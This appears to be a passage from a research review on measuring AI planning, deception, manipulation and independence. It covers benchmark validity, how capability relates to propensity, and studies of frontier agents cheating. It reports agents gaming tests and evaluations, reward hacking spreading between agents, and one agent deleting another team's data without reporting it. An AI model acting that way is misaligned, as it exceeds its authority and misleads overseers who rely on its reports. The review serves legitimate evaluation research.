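Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) point out in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that the results of factor analysis depend heavily on which models are in the sample. Two analyses only months apart found different structures, one with three factors and the other with one. Their method avoids this problem by estimating each model's abilities without reference to other models.

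In their method, GPT-4o followed written instructions to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales. Each scale measures how much a question demands of one thing, such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning or knowledge of natural science, from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions whose demand on that scale is at least as high as on any other. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, it should fail a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there is only 2.

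The resulting profiles predict success and failure fairly well. Given one success and one failure on kinds of task left out of training, the method rated the success as more likely about 81 per cent of the time. The figure was 79 per cent for a specially trained language model and 74 per cent for a simpler method. On entirely new benchmarks, the first method's figure fell to 75 per cent.

Most pairs of demands had low or moderate correlations. This shows that questions can require one skill without another, but it doesn't show that models have separate abilities, because a single ability could meet all the demands. Comparing models built in different ways gives better evidence. Knowledge rose mainly with a model's size. Models that reason step by step were better at logic and at modelling other minds, even some small models with little knowledge. If developers can raise one ability while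 leaving another low, the two are separate in a way that matters for controlling them.

Zhou and colleagues have no scale for planning, deception or manipulation. Their closest scale is mind modelling, which covers working out what other people believe and want. They warn that their results for it rest on only about 300 questions. Mind modelling improved along with logic, and strategic deception needs both.

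A scale for deception would be fairly easy to draft. Level 1 might be a single false answer to a trusting stranger, level 3 a false story that stays consistent through a long conversation, and level 5 a false account that an expert still believes after checking it against the logs. Testers would have to measure success by what the listener ends up believing, because a model can write a false statement without fooling anyone.

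### How often tests define what they measure

Researchers can't place a test on any such scale if its makers never decided what it should measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these benchmarks, 78.2 per cent defined the property they claimed to measure, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions were contested. So only about 41 per cent of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition.

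About half of the papers (53.4 per cent) gave any evidence that the test measured what its name suggested. Only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

Bean and colleagues found that 61.2 per cent of the benchmarks defined what they measured as a combination of several parts, and they recommend measuring each part separately. A test of manipulation would then give separate scores for deception and open pressure. They also suggest testing for background skills that could distort the result. For instance, a model may fail a planning test because it can't produce the required file format, and a quick test of formatting alone would reveal this.

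### Capabilities and propensities in the same table

Tests of the four abilities also differ in what they measure. *PlanBench* and its successors measure how well a model can plan, while MASK measures a model's tendency to lie. The persuasion experiments measure both capability and tendency, since only some of the models were told to manipulate.

A correlation between a capability and a propensity can't show whether two abilities are the same. Suppose two companies have models that plan equally well, but one company rewards its model for honest reports and the other for reports that sound successful. The second model will lie more often, although both could lie equally well if they tried. To compare capabilities with capabilities and propensities with propensities, researchers would need to fill both columns of a table such as this one.

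| Ability | Measured as a capability | Measured as a propensity |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Share of unfamiliar problems it solves | How often it considers later consequences without being told to |
| Deception | How often it fools a careful judge when told to | How often it misleads users unprompted |
| Manipulation | How far it shifts people's choices by manipulative means when told to | How often it uses such means unprompted |
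| Independence | Length of the tasks it can finish alone | How often it goes beyond its permission |

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) showed why the difference matters. The title refers to presenting a gain in capability as progress in safety. The researchers extracted a general factor that explained about 70 per cent of the variation among chat models on 12 capability benchmarks. They then correlated this factor with scores on safety tests, arranged so that a higher score always meant safer.

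| Safety test | What it examines | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising what is morally acceptable | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful conduct in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

Scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at about 0.82. TruthfulQA scores therefore correlated with general capability almost as strongly as scores on two mathematics exams correlate with each other, although researchers had often used TruthfulQA to study deception. The negative figures mean that more capable models behaved worse. *Safetywashing* tentatively distinguishes tests of moral knowledge, where scores rose with capability, from tests of propensity, where they did not, and warns researchers to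 check each new test rather than rely on this distinction.

These were chat models from 2024 or earlier. Later work has partly confirmed the pattern. Desai and colleagues used newer models and many more safety tests, and again found that ethics and bias benchmarks agreed better with capability benchmarks than with each other. But results from late 2026 suggest that the negative correlations were not permanent.

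### Does cheating follow capability?

In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models, and each model's score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Scores ranged from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

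The strongest models cheated least on Gray Swan's test, so the propensity to cheat did not simply rise with capability. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 on its capability index, Gemini 4 Argon 50, and the strongest open-weight model (one whose developer lets anyone download it) 46. On Gray Swan's test, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 per cent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 models in 8.0 to 19.5 per cent, and the four open-weight models in 16.6 to 44.1 per cent.

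This doesn't show that capability makes models honest, because the companies with the best models may also work hardest against cheating. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 per cent of runs, and its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, in 4.1 per cent. The estimates are also imprecise, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. If the strongest models also recognise tests more often, their low cheating scores would partly reflect that ability rather than honesty.

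More heavily trained models lied more on MASK, and the very capable GPT-5.6 Sol cheated heavily in METR's June 2026 tests. Within months, stronger models from the same company had the lowest cheating scores. Greater capability evidently does not determine whether a model becomes more or less prone to lie or cheat, and developers can change that propensity quickly.

Good behavior also isn't a single propensity. Faisal notes that the ranking reverses for resistance to indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting it.

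Cheating also covers different kinds of behavior. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. The deletion went beyond its authority, and the silence may or may not have been deceptive. A single cheating score can't separate exceeding authority from deception.

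### One model can have many rates

A propensity depends heavily on circumstances. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on six frontier models, with 20,111 agents. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, but had no record of teammates' work, 33 per cent cheated. The figure was 94 per cent among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat succeed. The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record. There, 70 per cent of agents that had earlier seen a cheat being accepted cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of the others.

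So the score of a cheating test depends on which situations its designers include. With Vaid's figures, the test would give a cheating rate of about 39 per cent if a tenth of the agents had seen an accepted cheat, and about 64 per cent if half had. A propensity score has the same weakness as the Legg-Hutter measure, because somebody has to decide how much each situation counts. A regulator could choose a mix of situations that matches ordinary use and publish it with the score.

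Propensities can also distort capability scores, as cheating did when METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's endurance. The AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. If some models cheat on a planning test and also lie on a deception test, the two scores will correlate even if planning and deception are unrelated. Researchers should therefore remove runs that involved cheating before calculating correlations.

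### Data that would settle the question

A study that could count the abilities would combine comparisons between models with experiments on a single model:

1. Choose models that came out within a few months of each other, from as many developers as possible.
2. Test planning, deception, manipulation and endurance as capabilities, each in at least two formats.
3. Estimate the general factor from other tests, and see what the scores still share once it is removed.
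4. Take several copies of one model, train each copy on one ability only, and retest every copy on all four.

The last step is the most informative because it does not depend on how companies spend their money. One copy might practise planning puzzles with no people in them, and another might practise bluffing games. The table lists the expected results.

| Evidence | Four abilities | One ability | Neither |
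|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of one ability in different formats | Agree closely | Agree closely | Often disagree |
| Tests of one ability, without the general factor | Still agree | Share almost nothing | Agree mainly when the format is the same |
| Training on one ability | Improves mostly that ability | Improves all four | Improves only tasks like those in training |

The planning program Scorpion Maidu cannot deceive or persuade anyone, so planning in the classical sense is separate from the other three abilities. In language models, the capabilities for planning and strategic deception may overlap a good deal, since step-by-step reasoning seems to help with both logic and understanding other people's beliefs. It is also a serious possibility that the four are neither separate abilities nor a single one. Looking ahead and following through already seem separable, and the right list may have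 six or eight narrower abilities.

Researchers would need a separate, fairly inexpensive experiment to test the propensities. They could train a model not to mislead its users, check that it deceives less often unprompted, and then ask it to bluff in a card game. If it bluffs as well as before, the training reduced how often it deceives but not its ability to deceive. A legal limit on how often models deceive would then treat this model differently from a limit on their ability to deceive.
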